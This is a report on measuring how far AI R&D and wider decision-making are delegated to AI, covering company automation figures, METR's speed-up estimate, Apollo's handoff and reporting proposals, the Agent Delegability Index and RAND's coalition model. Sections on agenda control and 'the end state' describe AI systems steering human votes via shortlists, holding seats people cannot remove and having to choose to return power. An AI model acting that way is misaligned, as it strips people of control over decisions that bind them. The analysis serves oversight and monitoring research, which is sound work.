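At a success rate of 46 percent, agents would complete about 9 percent of the work if researchers handed over a fifth of it, and about 37 percent if they handed over four fifths. The success rate could also fall while delegation grew, if researchers gave agents harder problems.

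| Measure | What it counts | Out of what total | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI-led work | Work at AL4 or above | Measured AI R&D work | 26% |
| Anthropic, code | Code written by Claude | Code added to the company's codebase | over 90% |
| OpenAI, agent workdays | Eight-hour blocks of agent running time | Human workdays in research | 5.7 to 1 |
| OpenAI, success rate | Tasks that agents complete | Two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents | 46% |

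OpenAI and Anthropic look almost the same when measured by how long their agents run. OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 workdays for every employee workday, and Anthropic's interactive agents worked about six hours for every hour its employees worked in August 2026. Yet AI led only 26 percent of Anthropic's research, so agents can account for most of the running time without leading most of the research. OpenAI's ratio can be converted to a share of 85 percent (5.7 of every 6.7 workdays), but comparing that with Anthropic's 26 percent doesn't show that OpenAI had handed over three times as much.

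The figures can't be added or averaged either, because one is a percentage of work and another is a ratio of hours. Money might provide a common unit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of AI R&D spending, along with how researchers divide their time. Two companies' spending shares would be easier to compare than their automation ratings. But the capital share would be high at any company that trains large models, even if people designed every experiment, and it would rise whenever chips became more expensive.

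### An outside estimate of the speed-up

All these figures come from the companies. The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

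METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

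The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis, with other reasonable choices giving figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models reduced it to 1.4, which METR says could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier research.

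METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Work that AI leads could not account for all of that. Even if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

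The calculation is rough, because it treats the 26 percent as a share of time and assumes that progress rises in proportion to the work done. But it suggests that much of the speed-up came from tasks that people still directed, or from experiments that nobody would have had time to run before. A company can therefore use AI to work much faster while its staff still make most of the decisions.

METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other developers. That motive is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to repeat the analysis. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway through the assessment.

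Anthropic's own estimate shows what such access can add. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

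Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A high automation figure might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it is hard to guess whether a company in that position would prefer a high figure or a low one.

### Work, review and decisions

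Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use the term "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI R&D to AI agents, which would be complete once no person directed, carried out, reviewed or authorised any of it. They divide it into three parts:

- **Work**, such as writing research code and preparing training data. Companies have handed over most of this.
- **Review**, which means checking what agents do and how well they do it. AI now does most of the first pass. At Anthropic it flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them.
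- **Decision-making**, which is the least advanced. It includes setting direction (choosing research questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving steps that would be costly or hard to undo if they were wrong).

In the executive summary of their report, they go further and infer from the 26 percent figure that companies are increasingly handing over decisions such as whether to deploy a model. But AI can lead a task while a person approves the output, and they note in the body of the report that people still control consequential decisions of this kind. The figure is better evidence about the smaller choices researchers make while working toward a result.

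Pistillo and colleagues also argue that measures of how much work AI does are saturated or soon will be. This is clearly true of Anthropic's code. If Claude writes more than 90 percent of it, that share can rise by less than 10 percentage points, however much more authority agents gain.

The ratio of agent workdays to human ones has no such ceiling, but it can grow so large that it means little. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran throughout, that was about 110,000 eight-hour agent workdays. For a research staff of 1,000, this project would add about 110 agent workdays per person, although people had handed over only one problem.

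### How an average can hide an automated line of research

Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide share of AI-led tasks can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose two labs each pursue ten lines of research, and each line has ten equally weighted tasks.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led tasks in data filtering | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| AI-led tasks in the other nine lines | 24 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
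| AI-led share of all tasks | 26% | 26% |
| Lines in which AI leads every task | 0 | 1 |

In Lab A, people closely direct most of the work in every line of research. In Lab B, agents can propose a new way to filter data, test it, interpret the result and build on it, while staff only supervise and approve. Both labs would report 26 percent. If people at Lab B took back a few tasks in other lines, its figure would fall, even though data filtering was as automated as before.

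Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful thing a person did was set the direction. They propose that companies report a level for each task category and flag every line of research that AI leads throughout. A person still approves the outputs at AL4, so a flag would not prove that nobody was in charge, but it would identify work to examine more closely.

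### What companies would report

The flag is part of a proposed reporting standard, which a US government centre for AI standards would develop. Companies would report their results to the government, publish them, or both, and outside assessors would check the results. The standard focuses on review and decisions because the volume of work is no longer very informative.

| Part of the process | What a company would report |
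|---|---|
| Review | The share of deliberately planted flaws that neither AI nor people catch |
| Review | The time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix |
| Setting direction | The automation level of each task category, with any line of research that AI leads throughout |
| Setting direction | The computing power that agents can spend on experiments without asking |
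| Authorisation | A list of decisions reserved for people |
| Authorisation | The share of deliberately flawed proposals that those people reject |
| Authorisation | Any reserved decision that an agent made anyway |

The list of decisions reserved for humans may be the easiest item to start with, because it needs no ratings or weights. It might include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, reducing the oversight of agents, and retiring a model. Epoch AI's task list already covers some large research decisions, such as whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but not decisions about oversight. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was considering human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it has not specified which ones.

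Two companies' lists would be comparable only if they defined the decisions reserved for people in the same way. If one company requires human approval for every training run that costs more than $1 million and another only for runs above $100 million, both could truthfully report that people approve all large runs. A list also shows only who has formal authority, so the standard pairs it with a seeded-error test, which checks whether the people who approve decisions catch deliberately planted errors.

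Companies would have to collect new data for most of these items, but not much for the automation levels. Anthropic has already rated its categories but published only the totals. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI already sorts its success rates by a common list of tasks. If both companies published an automation level for each task on that list, outsiders could compare the companies task by task, though someone independent would still need to check the ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor measures like these.

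The companies have moved closer to a shared measure of their models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. In December, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki had suggested that companies use loss to set limits on their models, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits. Loss can't measure delegation, because a model would have the same loss whether people or agents had designed its training.

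## Two attempts at a society-wide measure

An AI company can search its own records to find out how much of its research it has handed over to AI, but nobody can search the records of every employer, court and ministry in a country. Two projects from 2026 try to cover a whole society by other means. The Agent Delegability Index, by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, estimates how much of the world's work AI agents could take over. A mathematical model from RAND, an American research institute, describes which groups have the power to settle a collective decision and how AI could take that power away from people.

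### From a task to a country

The index starts from the task descriptions in O\*NET. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated each of the 18,796 tasks on the scale from no meaningful role for an agent to full delegation. They had to judge what agents available in October 2026 could technically do, regardless of what employers do or the law allows. When the models disagreed, as they did on 32.5 percent of tasks, the index used the lower level. Half of all tasks reached at least partial delegation, but only 2.4 percent reached full delegation.

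Each task's weight is its importance (1 to 5) times its frequency (1 to 7), both taken from surveys of American workers. An occupation's score is the share of its total weight that comes from tasks at partial or full delegation. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary clerk with three tasks.

| Task | Importance × frequency | Weight | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices | 4 × 6 | 24 | Full delegation |
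| Settle disputed invoices | 4 × 5 | 20 | Partial delegation |
| Carry files to the archive | 3 × 2 | 6 | No meaningful role |

The clerk's score is (24 + 20) / 50, or 88 percent. Counting only full delegation, it is 24 / 50, or 48 percent. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño converted the American occupations into 433 groups from the international classification that most countries use. They then averaged the scores for each of 146 countries, weighting each occupation by its number of workers. These countries have 2.3 billion workers in total.

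This method produced the headline figures of 35.2 percent of task time at least partly delegable and 2.5 percent fully delegable. The weights measure task time only loosely. An hourly task counts seven times as much as an equally important yearly one, although a full-time worker might do the hourly task 2,000 times as often. A partly delegable task also counts in full, even if an agent could do only half of it. A second version of the index, which uses the models' estimates of how much of each task's time an agent could take over, gives 29.5 percent.

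### Which work agents could take over

Office work scores far higher than manual work. The table shows the most common of the four barriers to delegation for each of five groups of occupations. In every group, that barrier is either a need for physical presence or a lack of access to systems, data or places.

| Occupations | At least partly delegable | Most common barrier | Share of task weight with that barrier |
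|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 81.8% | Access | 74.0% |
| Professionals | 69.9% | Access | 64.2% |
| Service and sales workers | 39.6% | Physical | 72.2% |
| Skilled agricultural workers | 17.4% | Physical | 90.3% |
| Elementary occupations, such as labourers | 12.3% | Physical | 94.1% |

Clerical workers score 78.3 percent, slightly less than managers, but have by far the most fully delegable work. Their tasks are mostly digital, and few require a responsible person's signature (10.8 percent of task weight) or personal trust (18.0 percent). Managers' tasks often involve both, so very little of their work is fully delegable.

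The result for managers is the most relevant to control, because managers make decisions that bind other people. About 93 percent of the delegable total is only partly delegable. If agents took over everything that the index rates as delegable, people would still have a part in nearly all of it, and their control would depend heavily on how carefully they checked the agents' work, which the index can't measure.

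The models' ratings also suggest that full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Very short tasks are often part of a physical or personal activity. Long ones combine several steps, and a single step that needs a person keeps the whole task at partial delegation. The same models estimated how long the tasks take, so this pattern reflects their judgements, not timed work.

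### The gap between rich and poor countries

In high-income countries 48.7 percent of task time is at least partly delegable, compared with 35.0 percent in upper-middle-income, 28.3 percent in lower-middle-income and 22.5 percent in low-income countries. Singapore has the highest score (64.2 percent) and Burundi the lowest (14.7 percent). On average, a country with twice the income per person scores about 5 points higher.

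The gap comes almost entirely from differences in the jobs people have. Suppose one country has 80 clerks for every 20 skilled farm workers, and another has the reverse. Using the world scores for these two groups, 66 percent of task time is delegable in the first country and 30 percent in the second, even though a clerk's score is the same in both.

That assumption may make the difference look smaller than it is. The index assigns a clerk in Burundi the same tasks as a clerk in Ohio, even if the one in Burundi keeps records on paper. An earlier O\*NET-based measure of which jobs people could do from home overstated the share in poorer countries for this reason. But when Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño replaced the American tasks with a European list of skills, the difference between a country and one twice as rich shrank from 5 points to about 3. The direction of the gap is well supported,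 but its size is less certain.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are consistent between models and when repeated. Kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.77 between Sonnet and Haiku. When each model rated 100 tasks a second time, it nearly always gave the same answers (0.97 for Sonnet and 0.88 for Haiku).

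But consistent ratings can still be too high or too low. Haiku's ratings alone would put 51.4 percent of task time at partial delegation or above, and Sonnet's alone 35.3 percent. The official figure of 35.2 percent is almost exactly Sonnet's because the lower rating counts whenever the two disagree. The published margin of error, from 33.9 to 36.7 percent, reflects uncertainty about the sample of tasks but not about the choice of model.

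The wording of the prompt matters even more. The main rating used a one-line instruction describing the model as an expert rater of occupational tasks. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also had both models rate 1,500 of the tasks under Claude Code's default instructions, which describe the model as a coding agent with tools. Sonnet then rated 56.8 percent of the tasks as at least partly delegable, up from 37.6 percent. Haiku's share rose only from 54.9 to 56.2 percent.

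A group led by Jiménez Londoño, working with student raters, rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. Their ratings agreed with Sonnet's much better under the neutral instruction (0.85) than under the coding one (0.61), which supports using the neutral instruction. They rated 45.7 percent of the tasks at partial delegation or above, compared with 36.7 percent in the models' combined rating. Taken together, these checks make any headline figure from about 35 to 50 percent defensible.

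The 2.5 percent figure for full delegation is less reliable. The human raters put 50 of the 300 tasks at that level, and the models put 42 of those 50 at partial delegation. Both sets of ratings implied that an agent could do most of the work in these tasks, but they differed on whether a person still had to check it. A small change in how strictly raters judge the need for checking could therefore make the figure several times larger.

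The human check is also weaker than planned. The researchers had registered a design in which three people would each rate all 1,500 tasks. To save time and money, they settled for 300 tasks, and they did not record who rated which, so nobody can calculate how much the raters disagreed. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the 1,500 tasks with access to web search and agreed closely with the other two (0.87). But all three models come from Anthropic, so their ratings may reflect the same assumptions about what agents can do.

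### Potential, not delegation

Before they collected the ratings, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño stated that a correlation above 0.80 with older exposure scores would mean that their index added little to them. The index had a 0.93 correlation with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, so it is not a new ranking of occupations, as they acknowledge. It contributes by separating partial from full delegation, recording the obstacles to delegation, and covering countries that most exposure research leaves out.

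The index tracks actual use less closely than it tracks exposure. Its correlation with Claude use is 0.69 across occupations and 0.86 across 101 countries, where use is measured per working-age person. The researchers predicted that middle-income countries would lag behind their potential, but found no sign of this. These figures cover only conversations with one company's product, which may not involve delegating any control.

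The index would stay at 35.2 percent whether every firm in the world banned AI agents or gave them all the work they could do. It therefore can't replace a count of delegated work, though it can serve as the denominator for one.

Even changes in potential will be hard to track. The index describes the technology of October 2026, and later versions will rate the tasks again for newer agents. If the next version reports 45 percent, agents may have improved, or a newer rating model may give higher ratings for the same abilities. To distinguish the two, researchers would also need the new model's ratings of what the 2026 agents could do.

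### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, study group decisions rather than tasks, and ask who can determine the outcome. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. A coalition (any set of members) is decisive for a choice if an option wins whenever all the coalition's members prefer it, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

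Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups have the power to settle outcomes;
- the size of minimal coalitions, or how many members must agree;
- the composition of minimal coalitions, or how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens to them as AI systems replace people.

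| AI members | AI share of seats | Only people | Mixed | Only AI | Can a proposal pass without any person's vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 6 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 9 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

With two AI members, the three people can outvote the AIs, and the AIs need at least one person's vote to win. With three AI members, the AIs can win without any person's vote. Each step raises the AI share of seats by 20 points, but the step from 40 to 60 percent changes which side can win alone.

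An average would hide this threshold. The average number of people in a minimal coalition falls steadily, from 1.8 with two AI members to 1.2 with three, while the coalition's size stays at three. The threshold shows up only in the full list of coalitions or in a separate check for groups without people.

The threshold also depends on the voting rule. If a proposal needs four of the committee's five votes, AIs can't pass anything alone until they have four seats, but they can block any proposal once they have two. Requiring more votes therefore preserves the need for human consent for longer, but it also gives the AIs a veto sooner.

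Counting coalitions shows which ones could form but not how often they do. Suppose the five members of the committee with three AIs vote independently and are each equally likely to vote yes or no. Each person then casts the deciding vote 37.5 percent of the time, the same as in an all-human committee. If the three AIs run on the same model and always agree, neither person ever casts the deciding vote. The list of coalitions is identical in both cases, so anyone applying the metrics would also need to know how alike the AI members are.

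### Three ways to lose influence

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people's collective agency can shrink. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in a decision. For example, the five-person committee might lose two seats because software now sorts the cases, which would reduce the size of a minimal coalition from three people to two. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide, as in the table. In AI agenda control, AI chooses the options that people vote on.

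RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, calls agenda control the subtlest of the three, because people may never learn that an excluded option existed. A vote on a vacant building shows how much power agenda control can give. Five human councillors can turn the building into a clinic, a library or a sports hall.

| Councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
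|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | Clinic | Library | Sports hall |
| Carol and Dev | Library | Sports hall | Clinic |
| Eve | Sports hall | Clinic | Library |

An AI system reads the proposals and shortlists two for a majority vote. The clinic would beat the library by three votes to two, the library would beat the sports hall by four to one, and the sports hall would beat the clinic by three to two. The AI can therefore make any of the three win by choosing the shortlist, without casting a vote or misleading anyone.

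The AI's power is unusually complete here because the councillors' preferences form a cycle. If most councillors preferred the clinic to each of the alternatives, the clinic would win whenever it was on the list, though the AI could still leave it out. In general, the AI can secure any option that would beat at least one other by listing only those two.

An analyst who looks only at the final vote would find ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three councillors and no AI. If the analyst includes the shortlist as part of the decision, even all five councillors together cannot guarantee the clinic, because the AI can keep it off the list. Each of the ten minimal coalitions then consists of three councillors and the AI, so the minimal size rises from three to four. An analyst can use the metrics to detect agenda control, but only if someone has noticed who writes the shortlist.

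Letting any councillor add an option would reduce the AI's control, provided the councillors knew what other options there were. They could find out by reading all the proposals, but the AI was meant to save them that work.

### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of this process as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. The clearest example would be a single AI system whose preference always prevailed. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far society is from this end state.

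To judge how close an institution is to losing human control, one has to know who belongs to its minimal coalitions as well as how many there are. If five people can act only by unanimous agreement, there is a single minimal coalition, made up of all five, and people have lost no control. A committee of five AIs that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, but people have no say in it.

The phrase "for all choices" matters too, because it includes the choice of who gets to decide. If the five-member committee controls its own membership, three people can vote to remove two AIs, but once AIs hold three seats, the two remaining people can't remove them. Most real committees answer to someone else, such as shareholders or a parliament, who could restore the human seats. People would permanently lose control only if AI were decisive in those bodies as well.

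Gafni (2025) gives a mathematical reason why such an end state might last. The paper, which is about voting in general and not AI, studies groups whose members can vote to replace their voting rule. If members expect one another's future preferences to behave like independent, fair coin tosses, dictatorship is the only rule that no alternative can replace. A group with a dictator therefore could not vote its way out. Groups would not necessarily drift towards dictatorship, though, since a majority could just as well adopt another democratic rule.

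Boudreaux gives more practical reasons in the RAND interview. AI systems in control would have to choose to return power. Even if no AI resisted, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

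### What data the model would need

The RAND model has no data series behind it. To apply it to one institution, researchers would need to list the institution's important decisions and, for each one, the rules for making it, everyone who takes part, and whoever chooses the options. They would have to repeat this about once a year, since a single result would show little about the direction of change.

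Company boards, panels of judges and legislatures have written rules and known members, so their formal coalitions are easy to identify. A legislature of 100 has about 10²⁹ minimal majorities, but a short formula gives the number with any given mix of members without listing them all. Party discipline, second chambers and vetoes make the calculation harder but still possible.

Who has real authority is harder to establish. In the committee of three people and two AIs, one of the people might always vote as her AI assistant recommends. If the assistant agrees with the AI members, AI effectively holds three votes and can win without any independent human judgement, although by official membership every majority still needs a person. The same could happen in a committee of five people if three of them followed the same assistant.

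Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how wide a range of decisions AI handles. These are useful warning signs, but they don't show whether an assistant's advice changed someone's vote. To show that, researchers would need random assignment like that in Anthropic's trial with the farming cooperative, and few boards would agree to it for real decisions.

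Moon and Boudreaux consider their metrics applicable to many kinds of decision-making processes. That seems right for bodies that vote, and perhaps for a chain of officials who must each approve a document. It is much less clear for markets and culture, which are central concerns for Kulveit and colleagues. If thousands of shops let AI set their prices, AI will have a large influence on the cost of living, even though no coalition votes on it. Calling each shop's owner decisive for that shop's prices would not capture the combined effect.

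RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess what each new AI model might do to human decision-making. An audit of the model alone would miss much of this effect, because one board can use a model to take minutes while another uses the same model to write its shortlist. Annual audits of a fixed set of institutions, starting with those whose rules and membership are already public, would be more informative.

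### The two measures compared

The table compares the index and the model on the five points for checking a measure of delegation.

| | Agent Delegability Index | RAND model |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Tasks that agents could at least partly take over | Groups that can settle a decision |
| Out of what total | Weighted tasks in the jobs of 146 countries | All such groups in one institution |
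| Who counts | Two language models, with checks by people and a third model | Nobody yet |
| How often | Once so far, for October 2026 | No data series |
| Does it reflect real authority? | No | Only if the groups reflect actual influence as well as formal rules |

Suppose a bank that has always required a loan officer's approval lets its AI system lend without it. The index would not change, because an agent could already do the work. The RAND metrics would change completely, because the minimal coalition for a loan would go from one person to one AI. But if the officers had spent the previous year approving every recommendation without reading it, most of the control would have passed to the AI before the bank changed its rule. An analyst using the RAND model would detect this only by testing how the officers decided each loan.

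## Whether the partial measures can be combined into one number

Neither the Agent Delegability Index nor the RAND model counts what people have actually delegated. Anyone who wants one number for a whole society would have to combine partial counts of loans, trades, purchases and so on, or find an existing quantity that rises and falls with delegation.

### How the partial measures compare

| Measure | Unit | Out of what total | What it records about who decided | How often | Who counts |
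|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lending at Upstart | Loans | Loans made with its models | Whether Upstart's staff intervened | Every quarter | The company |
| US futures trading | Contracts | All contracts traded at CME | Whether a program placed the order | About every two years until 2019 | The regulator's staff |
| Algorithmic management | Employees | All employees in the EU | Little, since advice and orders can both count | Occasional surveys | A public agency, from workers' answers |
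| Agents' purchases at Stripe | Dollars | All payments at Stripe | Nothing published | Occasional disclosures | The company |
| AI-written official texts | Sentences or documents | One collection of texts | Nothing | Occasional studies | Outside researchers |
| Claude Code sessions | Decisions | Decisions in a sample of sessions | Whether the user or Claude made each one | Occasional studies | The company, with its own model |
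| AI-led research at Anthropic | Tasks | Measured research work | One of six levels | Figures for two months of 2026 | The company, with its own model |

Averaging these measures would not be meaningful, even though most are percentages. They are shares of different things, such as futures contracts (70 percent) and research work (26 percent), and no two rows have the same unit and total.

Outsiders usually see only a result, such as an order or a letter, so their counts show little about whether a person or an AI system made the decision. The counts that show the most about this come from companies that study their own products, because the company that runs a system can see how the result came about. An index weighted toward real authority would therefore have to rely on the figures that outsiders can check least.

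Converting everything into a common unit would help, but neither money nor the time a person would have needed suits every task. Money suits loans, trades and purchases, but it would rank a £1 million exchange of shares between two funds far above the refusal of £400 a month in housing benefit, even though the refusal might leave a family homeless. Time suits letters and research tasks, but not a market maker's 20,000 quotes a day, because no firm would have paid people to send them by hand. Most of those quotes would not count as delegation if delegation means handing over something that a person would otherwise have done.

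### Computing capacity

AI chips are easier to count than decisions because a handful of companies design nearly all of them and disclose at least some information about sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses these disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports to estimate how many chips of each type reach customers. It then converts the counts into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip, much as amounts of different greenhouse gases are converted into carbon dioxide equivalents. The conversion divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

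The estimates are good enough to show a trend, although most of their 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two and a delivered chip may wait some time before a data centre switches it on. Juniewicz and You (2026) find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold.

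Capacity limits how much work AI can do at once, but the limit depends heavily on which models the chips run. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* what the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could support. If those chips ran today's most capable agents continuously, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If the same chips ran a cheaper model, the figure would be 8 billion, or 11 to 57 times as many, although the number of H100-equivalents would be unchanged.

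Even the growth rate depends on what the chips are used for. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

Companies also use much of their computing power for purposes other than serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and serving users in 2025, after spending a larger share on research in 2024. Its total capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025. If the share used to serve users rose from a third to a half, the capacity serving them grew about sixfold.

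The location of computing power is also a poor guide to where people have delegated control. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues, but a model that runs in Texas can refuse a loan in Kenya. Measures of computing power also count a chip used to generate cartoons the same as one used to decide benefit claims.

### Tokens processed

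Providers usually charge software developers by the token, so they have to count tokens accurately. Google's monthly total rose from 980 trillion tokens to more than 1.3 quadrillion within months, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. It later passed 3.2 quadrillion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's API alone, up 40 percent in three months. That is about 1.4 quadrillion a month.

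Token counts measure use, so they come closer to measuring delegation than chip counts do. But The Decoder argues that Google's token total mostly reflects computing effort. Suppose a bank's agent reads a loan file of 20,000 tokens and refuses the applicant. A second bank's agent rereads the same file at each of 30 steps and reaches the same decision, so it processes about 600,000 tokens. Each bank has delegated one decision. A loan officer who discusses a difficult case with a chatbot all afternoon and then decides for herself might use more tokens than the first bank's agent.

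The pace of change would also look different measured in tokens than in chips. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Labour's share of national income

The share of national income that goes to workers is the best measured of the three candidates. Statistical offices in many countries calculate it regularly from records that AI companies do not control. National accounts also avoid double counting, because they count only the value each firm adds to what it buys from others.

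It is also plausibly linked to the worry that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a falling labour share could be a sign that economies need people less.

Labour's share of income also changes for many reasons other than delegation to AI. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) found that the share had been falling in most countries since the early 1980s, and attributed about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods such as computers. A change in commodity prices alone can change the share. If a country earns £100 billion a year and pays £60 billion to workers, labour's share is 60 percent. If a higher oil price then adds £10 billion to profits, the share falls to 54.5 percent, even though nobody has delegated any more control to AI systems.

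Control can also pass to AI systems without affecting the labour share. Loan officers who approve every AI recommendation without reading it still draw their salaries, and the share falls only if the bank cuts their pay or dismisses them. The labour share is therefore better suited to measuring one late consequence of delegation, and analysts would still have to rule out other causes of a fall.

### How to build a composite index

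The alternative to a single existing quantity is a composite index, one number made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. The usual form is a weighted average:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each *x* is an indicator, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

In 2008, the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook on building indices that combine several measures into one number. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) summarises the handbook's ten steps. The builders first decide what the index should measure, then choose data, fill gaps and examine how the indicators relate to one another. Next they put the indicators on a common scale, weight and combine them, and test how much the result depends on their choices. Finally they check which indicators drive the result, compare the index with other measures,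 and present it. According to the handbook, a badly built index can send misleading policy messages and hide failures.

The weights given to the partial measures can determine whether the combined number rises or falls. In a hypothetical country, the share of trading done by algorithms falls from 80 to 75 percent in one year, while the share of workers managed by software rises from 40 to 45 percent and the share of government agencies' decisions made by AI rises from 5 to 15 percent.

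| Weights for trading, management and agencies | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (⅓ each) | 41.7 | 45.0 | +3.3 |
| By number of decisions (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 78.9 | 74.1 | −4.8 |
| By consequence (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 23.0 | 30.0 | +7.0 |

Whether the combined number rises or falls depends on the weights given to the partial measures. A minister could report that delegation had fallen and a campaigner that it had risen, with no error in either calculation, because they weighted the same measures differently.

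The handbook's step for testing robustness would show how often this happens. The change in the index is

−5 × (trading weight) + 5 × (management weight) + 10 × (agency weight)

The index rises for five sixths of all possible sets of three weights and falls for the other sixth. The rise may be less robust than this suggests, because the index falls when the weights are based on the number of decisions, and those are the only weights in the table that someone could get by counting. Weights by consequence look more sensible, since few people would say that one share trade matters as much as one refusal of benefits. But nobody can measure them, and a bank and a welfare charity would probably choose different ones.

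Scaling can reverse the result as well. The shares in the example are all percentages, but some indicators are not, such as the ratio of agent workdays to human ones. Index builders often convert indicators to a common range with the formula

scaled value = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest values come from some set of years or countries. Suppose trading has ranged from 70 to 85 percent, management from 10 to 60 and agency decisions from 0 to 50. Each point of trading then becomes 6.7 points on the new scale, while each point of the other two becomes 2. With equal weights, the index now falls from 45.6 to 44.4, although it rose before the scaling. The choice of range acts as a second set of weights, and readers are less likely to notice it.

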